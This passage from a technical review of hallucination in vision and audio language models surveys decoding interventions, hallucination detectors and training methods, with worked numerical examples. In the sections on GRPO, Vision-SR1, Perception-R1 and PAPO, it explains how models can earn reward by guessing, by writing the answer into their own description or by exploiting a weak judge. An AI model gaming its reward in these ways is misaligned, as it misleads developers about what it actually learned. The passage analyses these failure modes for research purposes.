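The result was similar for InternOmni, which its developers built from the vision-language model InternVL. About 71% of InternOmni's words about sounds were also InternVL's top prediction.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because half of the clips had matching sound. In those clips, a model that used the audio carefully would often choose the same words as one that used only the video. The preceding text also makes many words easy to guess, such as those that follow "the sound of a helicopter". Comparing only the first word that names each sound, and only in mismatched clips, would be more informative.

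### False details in the question

A question can contradict a clip even when the clip's sound and picture agree. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice this, using 500 film scenes, each one to five minutes long. One question asks what a man says after a certain line while "a loud drumbeat swells", but the music is a gentle string melody. The model can choose one of four answers, or say that a visual detail or an audio detail in the question is wrong.

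Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details, and four of them rejected none of the false audio details. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94.0% of the false visual details and 48.6% of the false audio details. But it was wrong on about half of the ordinary questions, partly because it chose the rejection options too often.

The models always had the option to object to a false detail, and warning them that the question might be false did not solve the problem. This makes it less likely that they detect the false detail and answer anyway, as a person might out of politeness.

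The researchers trained probes to detect from a model's internal activations whether a question contained a false detail. For vision, the probes were up to 86% accurate. The wording alone partly reveals whether a detail is false, since a classifier given only the text reached 73.4%. After the researchers removed what the text could predict, accuracy for vision was still 77–81% in seven of the eight models (the eighth had implausibly high scores). This suggests that the models' activations encode many of the visual conflicts that the models don't report.

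For sound, the probes scored only 65–70%, below the text-only classifier's 71.4%. The data also contained two ordinary questions for every false one, so always answering "ordinary" would score 67% if these figures are plain accuracies. These results therefore provide little evidence that the models detect false audio details internally.

The picture did not interfere in every model. Removing it raised Qwen3-Omni's rate of rejecting false audio details by 14.4 points, but changed the rate by at most one point in six of the other models and lowered it by 5.8 points in MiniCPM-o 2.6.

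### Do the models simply hear poorly?

A model that hears poorly might rely on what it sees instead. *Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeafTest, a set of very simple listening tasks such as counting sounds and deciding which of two is louder. Most leading models struggled with them. Across models, DeafTest scores correlated at 0.945 with accuracy on AV-Odyssey, the researchers' benchmark of 4,555 audio-visual problems.

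Gong and colleagues conclude that basic hearing limits audio-visual reasoning. The correlation is consistent with this, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, which would produce a correlation even if hearing did not limit reasoning. MMA-Bench provides better evidence of poor hearing. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got only 33.7% of the sound questions right even with black frames, when there was no picture to mislead it.

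Poor hearing can't be the whole explanation, though. Retraining on a modest number of clips raised that 33.7% to 82.5%, so the recordings contained enough information and the model could learn to use it. Telling silence from the noise of a crash should also be among the easiest listening tasks, yet Qwen3-Omni failed it on every muted clip. And blocking Qwen2.5-Omni's view added real sounds to its descriptions, which could not have happened if it had heard nothing useful.

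Whether a model fails to perceive a sound or perceives it but fails to use it may depend on what there is to hear. When Selvakumar and colleagues decoded audio tokens into words, the source of a sound, such as a drill or a horse, appeared fairly reliably. Actions appeared less consistently, and qualities such as "light music" were rare. A model could therefore detect a dog but omit it because the picture shows a car, and also be unable to tell how many times the dog barked. Better use of the sound would help with the omission, but counting the barks may require better audio perception.

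### What happens when a model reasons about sound?

Most of these tests asked for short answers or descriptions. When a model writes a long rationale, it can also drift from the sound by reasoning from its own words about a recording instead of the recording itself. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) describes this in MERaLiON2-Omni, the team's model for Southeast Asian languages and settings. Reasoning helped the model interpret clips shorter than ten seconds, but with clips longer than thirty seconds, its rationale gradually became less accurate about when the sounds occurred, which the paper calls "temporal drift".

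The version trained to reason also did worse on the team's own video benchmark, answering 81.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 87.5% for the version without this training. The length of the rationales isn't necessarily the cause. The developers had trained the model on a large set of purely textual rationales before adding a smaller set about images, sound and video, and this may have weakened its perception.

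The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a related problem in models that take sound but no video. These models often reason about a recording as if it were a transcript or a caption. Asked why a song is melancholy, a model may point to sad lyrics and ignore the minor key and falling melody. The report calls this "textual surrogate reasoning" and attributes it to training on rationales written by text-only models. The problem resembles the textual bottleneck that Dai and colleagues describe, except that the model may never have considered the acoustic details.

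To correct this, Step-Audio-R1's developers chose questions that require attention to features such as pitch, rhythm and timbre. The model wrote several rationales for each question, and a filter kept those that mentioned acoustic features, made sense and led to the right answer. The model trained on these, and the cycle repeated. In reinforcement learning, 80% of the reward was for a correct answer and 20% for including any reasoning. Without the reward for reasoning, the rationales shrank from about 3,000 tokens to fewer than 1,500, and accuracy on the audio benchmark MMAU was 76.5% instead of 77.7%.

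Step-Audio-R1 averaged 83.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for its predecessor, Step-Audio 2. The largest gain by far was on Big Bench Audio, from 59.1% to 98.7%. This benchmark consists of logic problems read aloud, which a model should be able to solve from a good transcript. On MMAU, a broader test of audio understanding, Step-Audio-R1 scored slightly lower than Step-Audio 2 (77.7% against 78.0%), but it gained 11.6 points on MMSU, another test of audio understanding.

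These results show that the model became better at reasoning about spoken problems, but they are weaker evidence that it relies more on what it hears. The filter checked whether a rationale mentioned acoustic features, and a model can learn to write about a minor key without using the key to reach its answer. Playing the same song in a major key, with the lyrics unchanged, would show whether the explanation and the answer change with the key.

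## Can errors be caught or prevented while the model is writing?

Anyone who runs an open model can try to reduce its false statements without retraining it. They can change the scores the model uses to pick its next word, change what it attends to, or check each object as the model names it. Researchers have developed most of these methods on captions of everyday photographs.

### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

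Contrastive decoding chooses tokens by comparing predictions made with the true input and with a degraded one. Many later methods build on visual contrastive decoding (VCD) or respond to it. At each step, VCD runs the model once with the real picture and once with a copy covered in random noise. Each run gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. VCD combines the two:

$$\text{score} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(\text{true image}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(\text{degraded image})$$

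The number α sets the strength of the contrast and is commonly 1. Suppose a photograph shows an unripe banana and the model is about to name its colour:

| Word | True image | Degraded image | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| green | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.6 − 1.0 = 4.2 |

Using the true image alone, the model would choose "yellow". But "yellow" scores almost as high when the image is unreadable, which suggests that the word comes from the language prior. "Green" loses most of its score when the image is unreadable, so the formula favours it.

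The subtraction can also promote absurd words. If "purple" scored 0.2 with the true image and −5.0 with the degraded one, its combined score would be 5.4, higher than that of "green". VCD therefore applies a plausibility cut-off, discarding every word whose probability with the true image is below a fraction β of the most likely word's. "Purple" is only 0.06 times as likely as "yellow" (the exponential of 0.2 − 3.0), so a β of 0.1 removes it but keeps "green", which is 0.67 times as likely as "yellow".

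VCD fails when a wrong word also depends on the picture. Suppose the banana is ripe but lies on green leaves, and the leaves raise the score of "green" from 1.0 to 2.6. The scores match the earlier example, so VCD changes a correct "yellow" to a false "green". It also strengthens misperceptions, because a misreading of the picture affects the scores only when the picture is present. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes the same problem with text. If a document contains a wrong date, contrasting predictions with and without the document can make that date more likely. Huang adds that a degraded run may lose ordinary language ability along with the evidence, in which case the subtraction removes more than a bias.

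### Where did the gains come from?

VCD raised scores on POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, but *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls these results highly misleading. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked inside the models for an explanation. They compared VCD with two variants. One degrades the instruction instead of the picture by giving the model a misleading role, and the other keeps only the least useful image tokens.

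The researchers took POPE questions that a model had answered "yes" and measured how far each method moved the model away from that answer. A method that targets hallucinations should move the model further from a false "yes" than from a true one. VCD did so in 52.3% of random pairs of one false and one true "yes", which was statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The misleading instruction did so in 63.9% of pairs, and the method with the least useful image tokens did so in 69.1%.

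Bendre and colleagues conclude that the correction is unrelated to hallucination. That fits VCD, but the other two methods show a weak relation. Even so, the method that keeps the least useful tokens raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 3.11 when "yes" was true and 1.61 when it was false, so it also made false "yes" answers more likely.

For captions, Bendre and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the plausibility cut-off, which removes unlikely words. Sampling with the cut-off resembles greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely word instead of choosing at random according to the words' probabilities. Greedy decoding alone accounts for most of the reported gains. When the researchers replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the cut-off, the benchmark scores stayed the same or improved.

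The comparisons by Zhao and colleagues also suggest that how the model picks words matters more than the contrast. On POPE's random questions, LLaVA-1.5 got 82.9% right with plain sampling, 81.8% with VCD, and 86.7% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, VCD lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 26.9%.

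### Making the model attend to the picture

OPERA and PAI, two methods from 2024, target the model's attention. OPERA adds a penalty during beam search when attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens that seem to summarise the text so far. PAI increases attention to the image tokens in every head and contrasts the resulting prediction with one made from the text alone.

Reports differ on how well PAI works. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that PAI cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 52.0% to 33.5% with beam search. The published figure for OPERA in the same comparison is 44.6%. *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured a smaller drop with PAI, from 56.6% to 54.0%, on the same model under different decoding settings.

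Boosting attention can also make the text repetitive. Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 images with and without an attention boost, using greedy decoding both times. With the boost, the share of redundant two-word sequences rose from 9.4% to 15.4%, and the average length of the longest repeated passage in a caption rose from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. The caption for a pan of rice and vegetables became a loop of "rice pilaf with rice and rice pilaf". CHAIR would not penalise this loop, because the image does contain rice.

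Captions averaged 96 tokens with the boost and 91 without it, so the boost did not simply cut the text short. But a caption that repeats itself has less room for new objects, whether or not they are in the image, and its CHAIR score can improve for that reason alone.

### Intervening only at certain words

Newer methods try to avoid this damage by stepping in less often. Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, check the model's attention after punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and". Their method, from March 2026, works as follows:

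1. When the model writes such a token, a program picks out the nouns and adjectives since the previous one.
2. It maps where in the picture the model is attending.
3. It makes a second map of the regions that most affect the scores of those nouns and adjectives.
4. If the two maps overlap enough, SAGE sharpens the model's attention on the regions it already favours. If not, it spreads the attention more widely.

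The choice of these tokens rests on the finding that 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five steps after one of them. But errors scattered at random would produce about the same figure. For example, in the middle sentence of a caption, "A woman sits on a bench, a dog lies beside her, and a bicycle leans against the wall," 16 of the 18 words (89%) come within five steps after a punctuation mark or "and".

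An ablation gives better support for this timing. When the intervention came every ten tokens instead of at these marks, 39.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, compared with 21.3% for SAGE. But SAGE would also intervene more often than every ten tokens in captions with many commas, so frequency may matter as well as timing.

SAGE's 21.3% is uncertain. It is an average over captions with limits of 256 and 512 tokens, and the best rival method scored 25.7%. In a separate test with the same settings and the 512-token limit, SAGE scored 29.7%. The limit should hardly matter, because LLaVA-1.5's captions are usually about 100 words long. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the newest model in the study, one rival did slightly better than SAGE (20.1% against 21.1%).

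Context-aware attention intervention, which Lei and colleagues published in June 2026, acts only in the model's deepest layers, and only when the prediction there has high entropy, meaning the model is uncertain. It then raises each image token's attention score according to how similar the token is to the word being processed.

The method is more selective about when to act than about where, because most of its boost goes to the whole image. Its formula adds between 27% and 73% to an image token's score, even if the token is unrelated to the current word. For example, if two image tokens both have a score of 2, the exponentiated score is multiplied by 3.5 for a token with a similarity of 0.5 to the current word, and by 2.7 for one with a similarity of 0.

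Choosing when to apply the boost still seems to help. On LLaVA-1.5, this boost alone cut the share of captions with an invented object from 56.6% to 43.6%, and adding a contrast with a text-only prediction cut it to 39.6%. PAI's uniform boost, without contrast, cut it only to 54.8%. Lei and colleagues tuned their own method but ran its rivals with default settings, which probably widened the gap.

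A confident error doesn't trigger the method. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 mentions a plane that isn't in the picture, and its entropy stays below the threshold throughout.

### Telling true mentions from false ones

A detector scores each object mention by how likely it is to be false. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random false mention scores higher than a random true one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

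Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida. Their Prelim Attention Score measures how much the model attends to its own earlier text when it names an object:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text written so far}} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

The score is the share of attention on the model's own text, averaged over the heads of the first layer. A high score suggests that the model inferred an object from what it had written, as when "plate" and "knife" lead to "fork". The model already computes these attention weights, so the score requires almost no extra computation. It reached an average AUROC of 85.0% on three models from 2023.

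The researchers also tested the idea more directly by comparing each prediction with the average prediction for other pictures. If swapping the picture barely changes an object's score, the object probably came from the text. The best version of this test reached only 82.2%, and it requires an extra run for each class of object, or 80 on MSCOCO.

Some of PAS's success may come from an object's position in the caption, because dilution tends to give the text a growing share of attention and false objects tend to appear late. Zohrabi and colleagues found that a detector using only an object's position and how often the caption repeats it reaches 81.7%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples, but PAS may add only a few points to what position provides.

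An object's position in the caption can even reverse the apparent link between attention and hallucination. Suppose a model puts 30% of its attention on the image when it names a true object early in a caption and 10% when it names one late, while the figures for false objects are 32% and 12%. If 80% of true objects but only 20% of false ones come early, the averages are 26% for true objects and 16% for false ones. Attention to the image is then lower on average for false objects, although it is higher at every position. Zohrabi and colleagues observed this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. At most positions, the model put at least as much attention on the image for false objects as for true ones.

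Their detector, HaloProbe (April 2026), therefore keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. One small network estimates the probability *f* that an object is real from the attention of every head and the model's confidence. Its training examples contain equal numbers of true and false objects for each position, so it can't use position as a shortcut. A second network estimates the probability *g* from position and repetition alone. The combined probability is

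$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal evidence suggests that an object is not real, with *f* = 0.2. Early in a caption, where 90% of objects are real, *p* is still 0.69. Later, where only 60% are real, *p* is 0.27.

HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5. It did much worse on false objects near the start of a caption and true ones near the end, where position is misleading, and classified only 62.3% of them correctly.

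### What can a detector do with a suspicious object?

Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the objects that HaloProbe flagged. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5. A combined score for accuracy and coverage did not fall for either model, so the edits did not simply remove most of the content. In another version, the model writes five continuations at a time, and HaloProbe picks the best one every 20 tokens. Neither version changes the model's attention, so neither produces the loops that boosting can cause.

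*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes verifier-guided decoding, which checks each object as soon as the model names it. If the object looks false, the method deletes the text from that word on, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there.

The verifier measures how much each attention head attends to the picture and to the start-of-sequence token, which is an attention sink. When LLaVA-1.5 names an object that isn't in the picture, attention to this token rises in 455 heads and falls in the other 569. Averaging over all heads is therefore useless for detection, with an AUROC of 50.4%, but a weighted combination that accounts for each head's direction works well. With picture attention and the model's confidence included, the AUROC was 92.7% to 93.9% across six model configurations, compared with about 70%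 for confidence alone.

Position explains part of this result too, since position and object type together reach 79.4%. Among mentions of the same type of object at similar positions, the verifier still reaches 88.2%, so it detects more than position.

An experiment also ties the pattern to visual evidence. When the researchers masked the named object in a picture, one head shifted attention from the picture to the start token, and another shifted attention from the start token to the text. As a control, they masked an equal area elsewhere in the picture.

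On AMBER, 7.8% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were invented. The method cut this to 4.4%, while the captions still covered 50.8% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.0% before. In the same test, Owl, which adjusts attention to both image and text, also reached 4.4%, but its captions averaged 69 words and covered only 34.9% of the annotated objects. The method depends on a good detector, because rewriting objects based on confidence alone raised the share of invented objects to 8.5%.

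The results were less favourable on Qwen2-VL. Invented objects fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage fell from 68.4% to 55.6%, so the verifier also removed many real objects.

Both HaloProbe and this verifier learned from CHAIR's labels on MSCOCO photographs, and CHAIR is also the main test of both, so they may partly have learned to predict CHAIR's mistakes. Yang and colleagues checked for this by applying the unchanged verifier to 4,500 images from another collection, with labels from a different source. The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. The improvement is statistically clear but much smaller than on MSCOCO, perhaps partly because these captions averaged only 12 words.

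### How much does the picture still influence later words?

SAFE, the September 2026 method from Zhao and colleagues, measures the picture's influence on each word directly. It runs the model with and without the picture's features and compares the log-probabilities of a word *w*:

$$\Delta_t(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{with picture}) - \log P(w \mid \text{without picture})$$

In 30 captions by LLaVA, the average fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second. With natural logarithms, this means the picture made a typical word about 1.5 times as likely in the first half, but only 1.07 times as likely in the second. In Shikra, another model from 2023, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

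This is better evidence of fading influence than a fall in attention, because it measures an effect on the words themselves. But a low value doesn't show that the model has stopped using the picture correctly. Once a caption has mentioned a bicycle, the word "bicycle" is easy to predict from the text, so removing the picture makes little difference.

The score is also a weak detector, with an AUROC of 58.8%. In the lowest-scoring tenth of words, 1.60% were hallucinated, compared with 0.43% in the second-highest tenth. This AUROC isn't directly comparable with those of the other detectors, because the test seems to include all words, and words like "the" and "of" hardly depend on the picture even in a perfect caption.

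SAFE tries to prevent errors by lowering the scores of words that depend little on the picture. Correcting for caption length nearly erased its advantage on LLaVA-1.5 and left it behind OPERA and VCD on Shikra (0.74% per word, against 0.59% and 0.60%, where lower is better).

### Do these methods work for long reasoning?

The extra time varies widely. Except for SAFE's, the figures below are relative to ordinary decoding, and the studies measured them on different hardware:

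| Method | Extra time | Newest models tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 140% | Qwen-VL (2023) |
| PAI | 2% without contrast, 38% with it | Qwen-VL (2023) |
| Context-aware intervention | 3% without contrast, 47% with it | Qwen-VL (2023) |
| Prelim Attention Score | almost none | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra (2023) |
| SAFE | about twice the cost of comparable methods | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Shikra (2023) |
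| SAGE | 11% | Qwen2-VL (2024) |
| Verifier-guided decoding | 61% | Qwen2-VL (2024) |
| HaloProbe | five continuations at a time, or a call to GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 (2025) |

HaloProbe has the best evidence on relatively recent models, but those are small open models, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Nearly all the tests in these studies used captions or short answers. The visual-entropy rule of Ma and colleagues and the attention veto of Raghu and Pandev are more relevant to long rationales, because their tests used models that reason before answering.

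Methods that work on captions may not work on rationales. A word that depends only on earlier text is suspicious in a caption, but it may be right in a rationale. In "four minus two is two", for example, the last word should follow from the text, not the picture. A method that penalises such words can interfere with sound reasoning. SAFE may have done so on MMMU's science questions, where LLaVA-1.5 got 23.3% right with it and 32.0% with plain sampling. The model's overall MMMU score was almost unchanged (34.1% against 33.7%).

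Detectors that check objects also miss other kinds of error. If a model writes "There are four chairs" in its rationale when there are three, a detector that only checks whether chairs are present won't catch the mistake. Zohrabi and colleagues adapted HaloProbe to AMBER's yes/no questions about attributes, where it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 88.1%. To use it on rationales, someone would first have to label many true and false statements from them, including statements about numbers, positions and actions.

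## Can training keep reasoning tied to the input?

Methods that intervene during generation leave the model unchanged, so they must be applied again for every response. Training changes the model's weights and could, in principle, make it check the picture by default, but whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

### Why can a guess earn as much as a careful look?

Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the final answer. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model writes several responses to the same question. A program gives each response a reward *R* of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

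$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive, training makes every token of that response more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely.

Suppose a model is asked how many mugs are on a table in a photograph, and the correct answer is three. One response identifies a blue, a white and a striped mug and answers "three". Another describes a family of three at breakfast, although nobody is in the picture, and answers "three" because each person needs a mug. Two more responses answer "two" and "four". Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first two responses the same score of +1, so training encourages both equally, even though one invented a family. Adding a reward for the right format doesn't help,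 since the zooming models that Liu and colleagues tested could earn it with a close-up of any part of the image.

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about a right triangle that wasn't in a geometry figure but still guessed the correct answer. After training on correct answers alone, the model made a similar mistake and again guessed correctly. The researchers compared its perception before and after this training on 50 maths problems and found a difference in only six. They conclude that answer-only training fails to improve perception, but a sample this small would have shown a statistically significant change only if all six differences had been improvements or all six had been declines.

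Over many questions, looking should still bring more reward than guessing if it produces more correct answers. If looking gives the right answer 90% of the time and guessing 50%, the average reward per question is 0.4 higher for looking. If guessing is right 85% of the time, the difference is only 0.05. The incentive to look therefore depends heavily on how easy the training questions are to guess.

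*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that models trained without any visual information, but tested with images, achieved about half of the usual improvement at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. Long training with real images could even weaken grounding while the benchmark gains persisted.

The same study also shows that rewarding a model only for its answers can teach it to look at the image, mainly when it has no easier way to get the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at finding a target in crowded scenes denser than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with plain grey images produced essentially none of this gain. When the researchers added a caption that answered the training question, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward were the same.

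### Learning from pairs of responses

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same picture and question, one grounded and one hallucinated. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid v, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid v, x)}\right)$$

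Here *v* is the picture, *x* the question, *y*<sup>+</sup> the grounded response and *y*<sup>−</sup> the hallucinated one. Each fraction compares the probability of a response under the model being trained (*p<sub>θ</sub>*) with its probability under a frozen copy made before this training (*p*<sub>ref</sub>). The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. The loss falls as the grounded response becomes more likely relative to the hallucinated one.

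The loss depends only on the relative change in the two responses' likelihoods, so it can improve even when the model becomes less likely to write the grounded response. For example, it improves if the grounded response becomes half as likely and the hallucinated one a tenth as likely.

A model can also reduce the loss without using the picture. Both responses come with the same picture, so if the grounded ones tend to be shorter or more cautious, the model can learn to write that way.

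Two methods from 2024 addressed parts of this problem. For RLHF-V, people corrected the hallucinated passages in a model's responses, so the original and corrected versions differed mainly in those passages. mDPO added pairs with the same text but different pictures, and trained the model to give the text a higher probability with the true picture than with a cropped one. It also added an "anchor" term, which discourages the model from making the good response less likely.

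### Do clean rationales lead to clean answers?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, adapted preference training to models that write rationales. They first used the CHAIR metric to check rationales and answers separately for invented objects. Answers almost never contained invented objects when the rationale had none. When the rationale did contain them, most answers did too, though a noticeable share did not.

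Fang and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but they sorted existing responses without changing any rationales. A simple picture could make both the rationale and the answer easy to get right. The experiments in which researchers planted or corrected errors are better evidence that the rationale affects the answer.

C3PO trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model writes rationales, and a separate program called LLMLingua-2 scores how important each token is. To remove text that competes with the picture for attention, the researchers delete the lowest-scoring 10% of tokens, mostly function words and transitions. They then train the model on the shortened rationales with its original answers.

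Such a small cut can hardly reverse dilution. In the earlier example with 576 image tokens, shortening the reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 1,800 would raise the image's share of attention from 6.6% to 7.2%.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument based on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good intermediate text *Z* keeps what is relevant to the correct answer *Y* and drops the rest of the input *X*. It tries to minimise

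$$L_{\text{IB}} = I(X;Z) - \lambda\, I(Y;Z)$$

where *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another. The paper proves that deleting tokens never makes this quantity worse. But the proof assumes that the deleted tokens contain no further information about the correct answer, which is the main thing one would want to check.

In the second stage, Qwen3-VL-30B receives the picture, the question, a reference answer and the rationale from the model being trained, and corrects the rationale with as few changes as possible. The corrected rationale and the reference answer form the preferred response. The model being trained generates three rejected responses: one generated normally, one with 30% of the picture masked, and one from a prompt to invent plausible details. The training examples come from 20,000 picture-question pairs. The objective combines a DPO loss on the rationales alone,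 another on rationales and answers together, and an anchor term like mDPO's.

The table shows results for five 7-billion-parameter models. Where a cell has three figures, they are for the original model, the model after compression alone, and the model after both stages. For the third column, a small GPT-4o model judged the sentences against human annotations.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Hallucinated sentences | Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions |
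|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% → 40.0% → 35.0% | 40.7% → 36.7% → 37.9% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% → 39.7% → 35.3% | 30.6% → 29.2% → 26.3% | 82.9% → 84.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% → 40.7% → 40.0% | 30.6% → 29.3% → 28.1% | 83.3% → 85.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% → 35.3% → 35.0% | 29.8% → 31.0% → 27.9% | 84.4% → 85.6% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% → 41.3% → 38.0% | 32.1% → 29.9% → 28.5% | 82.3% → 84.0% |

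The full method improved every model on all three measures, and accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points. The descriptions generally became more detailed, so brevity probably doesn't explain the gains. But the gains are modest. The captions cover only 300 pictures, so R1-Onevision's improvement of 1.7 points amounts to five captions. The researchers also tuned one setting for each model using its results on the first two measures, which may slightly inflate those results.

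Further tests on Orsta-R1 cast doubt on how much the focus on rationales contributes. Without the loss on the complete response (rationale and answer), 39.7% of captions contained an invented object, the same as with compression alone. Without the loss on only the rationale, the figure was 37.3%. Training on the complete response therefore seems to have mattered more than training on the rationale alone.

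### Can a reward make the model use the picture?

Other researchers have changed the reinforcement learning itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a small model after GRPO training and attributed 67% of them to misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, hides about 60% of the picture and rewards the model if this changes the probability of its response *o* to the question *q*:

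$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p_\theta(o \mid q, I)\;\|\;p_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\,\big]$$

The last term measures how much the model's predictions differ between the true picture *I* and the masked one. In a manual check, PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%.

The added term rewards a difference between the response's probability with the true picture and its probability with the masked one, whether or not the response is right. PAPO computes the term as *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the first probability divided by the second. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the term is 2.4. If the model lowers the second to 0.001, the term rises to 493, although the model reads the true picture no better than before. The model could lower that probability just by reacting to the masked patches.

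A similar failure does occur in training. With γ set to 0.04, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues found completely unrelated words in the rationales of a larger model that collapsed. They prevented most such failures by penalizing the model when its predictions became too uncertain, but training with γ at 0.04 still failed.

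*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a successor, targets its intervention more precisely. It takes the image tokens that receive unusually high attention from the question's words and replaces their content with the average of all image tokens. The model again gets a bonus if its predictions change. But if the model attends to the wrong object, this method suppresses that object and rewards the model for depending on it. In their comparison, PAPO scored slightly lower on POPE than plain GRPO (86.5% against 87.1%), so making a model depend more on a picture doesn't necessarily help it tell which objects are there. CFPO scored 87.9%.

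A different approach is to make the model answer from its own description. In the method of Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, the model first writes a description *c*, then its reasoning and answer. It then gets only the question and its description, without the picture, and tries again. It earns a second reward if it still reaches the correct answer *a*\*:

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer from } (c, q) \text{ is } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

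The model can earn this reward by guessing the answer and writing it into the description. If the answer is easy to guess, it can do so even when the description contains nothing else useful.

Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly when Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't find the answer from that model's description. The added reward lowered this rate only slightly, from 10.4% to 9.4% in the smaller model and from 10.1% to 9.8% in the larger one. The larger model's unweighted average across the seven benchmarks is 8.7% with or without the reward, so its reported drop probably depends on how the benchmarks were weighted.

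Perception-R1 instead checks the response against a list of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved geometry problems, and a text-only model extracted visual facts from its correct solutions, such as the length of a side. During training, a judge model checks which of the *m* facts appear in the response:

$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

Here *o<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds fact *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The judge reads only text, and invented facts don't lower the score, so a model could list many plausible facts, some of which might match. With a weak judge, the reward rose quickly, but the model ended up less accurate on two maths benchmarks than before training. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the judge's mistakes.

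With suitable settings, all four methods raised average accuracy above that of answer-only training on the same data. The models here are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and each study used its own set of benchmarks, so the rows can't rank the methods:

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Answer-only reward → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | 7 billion | 58.8% → 61.7% |
| CFPO | 3 billion | 53.9% → 55.3% |
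| Vision-SR1 | 7 billion | 50.7% → 52.2% |
| Perception-R1 | 7 billion | 50.6% → 53.0% |

The average scores don't show some of the causes of these gains. About 60% of PAPO's gain comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. PAPO's largest reported improvement, a relative gain of 17.5%, was measured against a comparison model whose training had collapsed. Perception-R1 also penalises repetitive text, and that penalty accounts for about 1 point of its 2.4-point gain.

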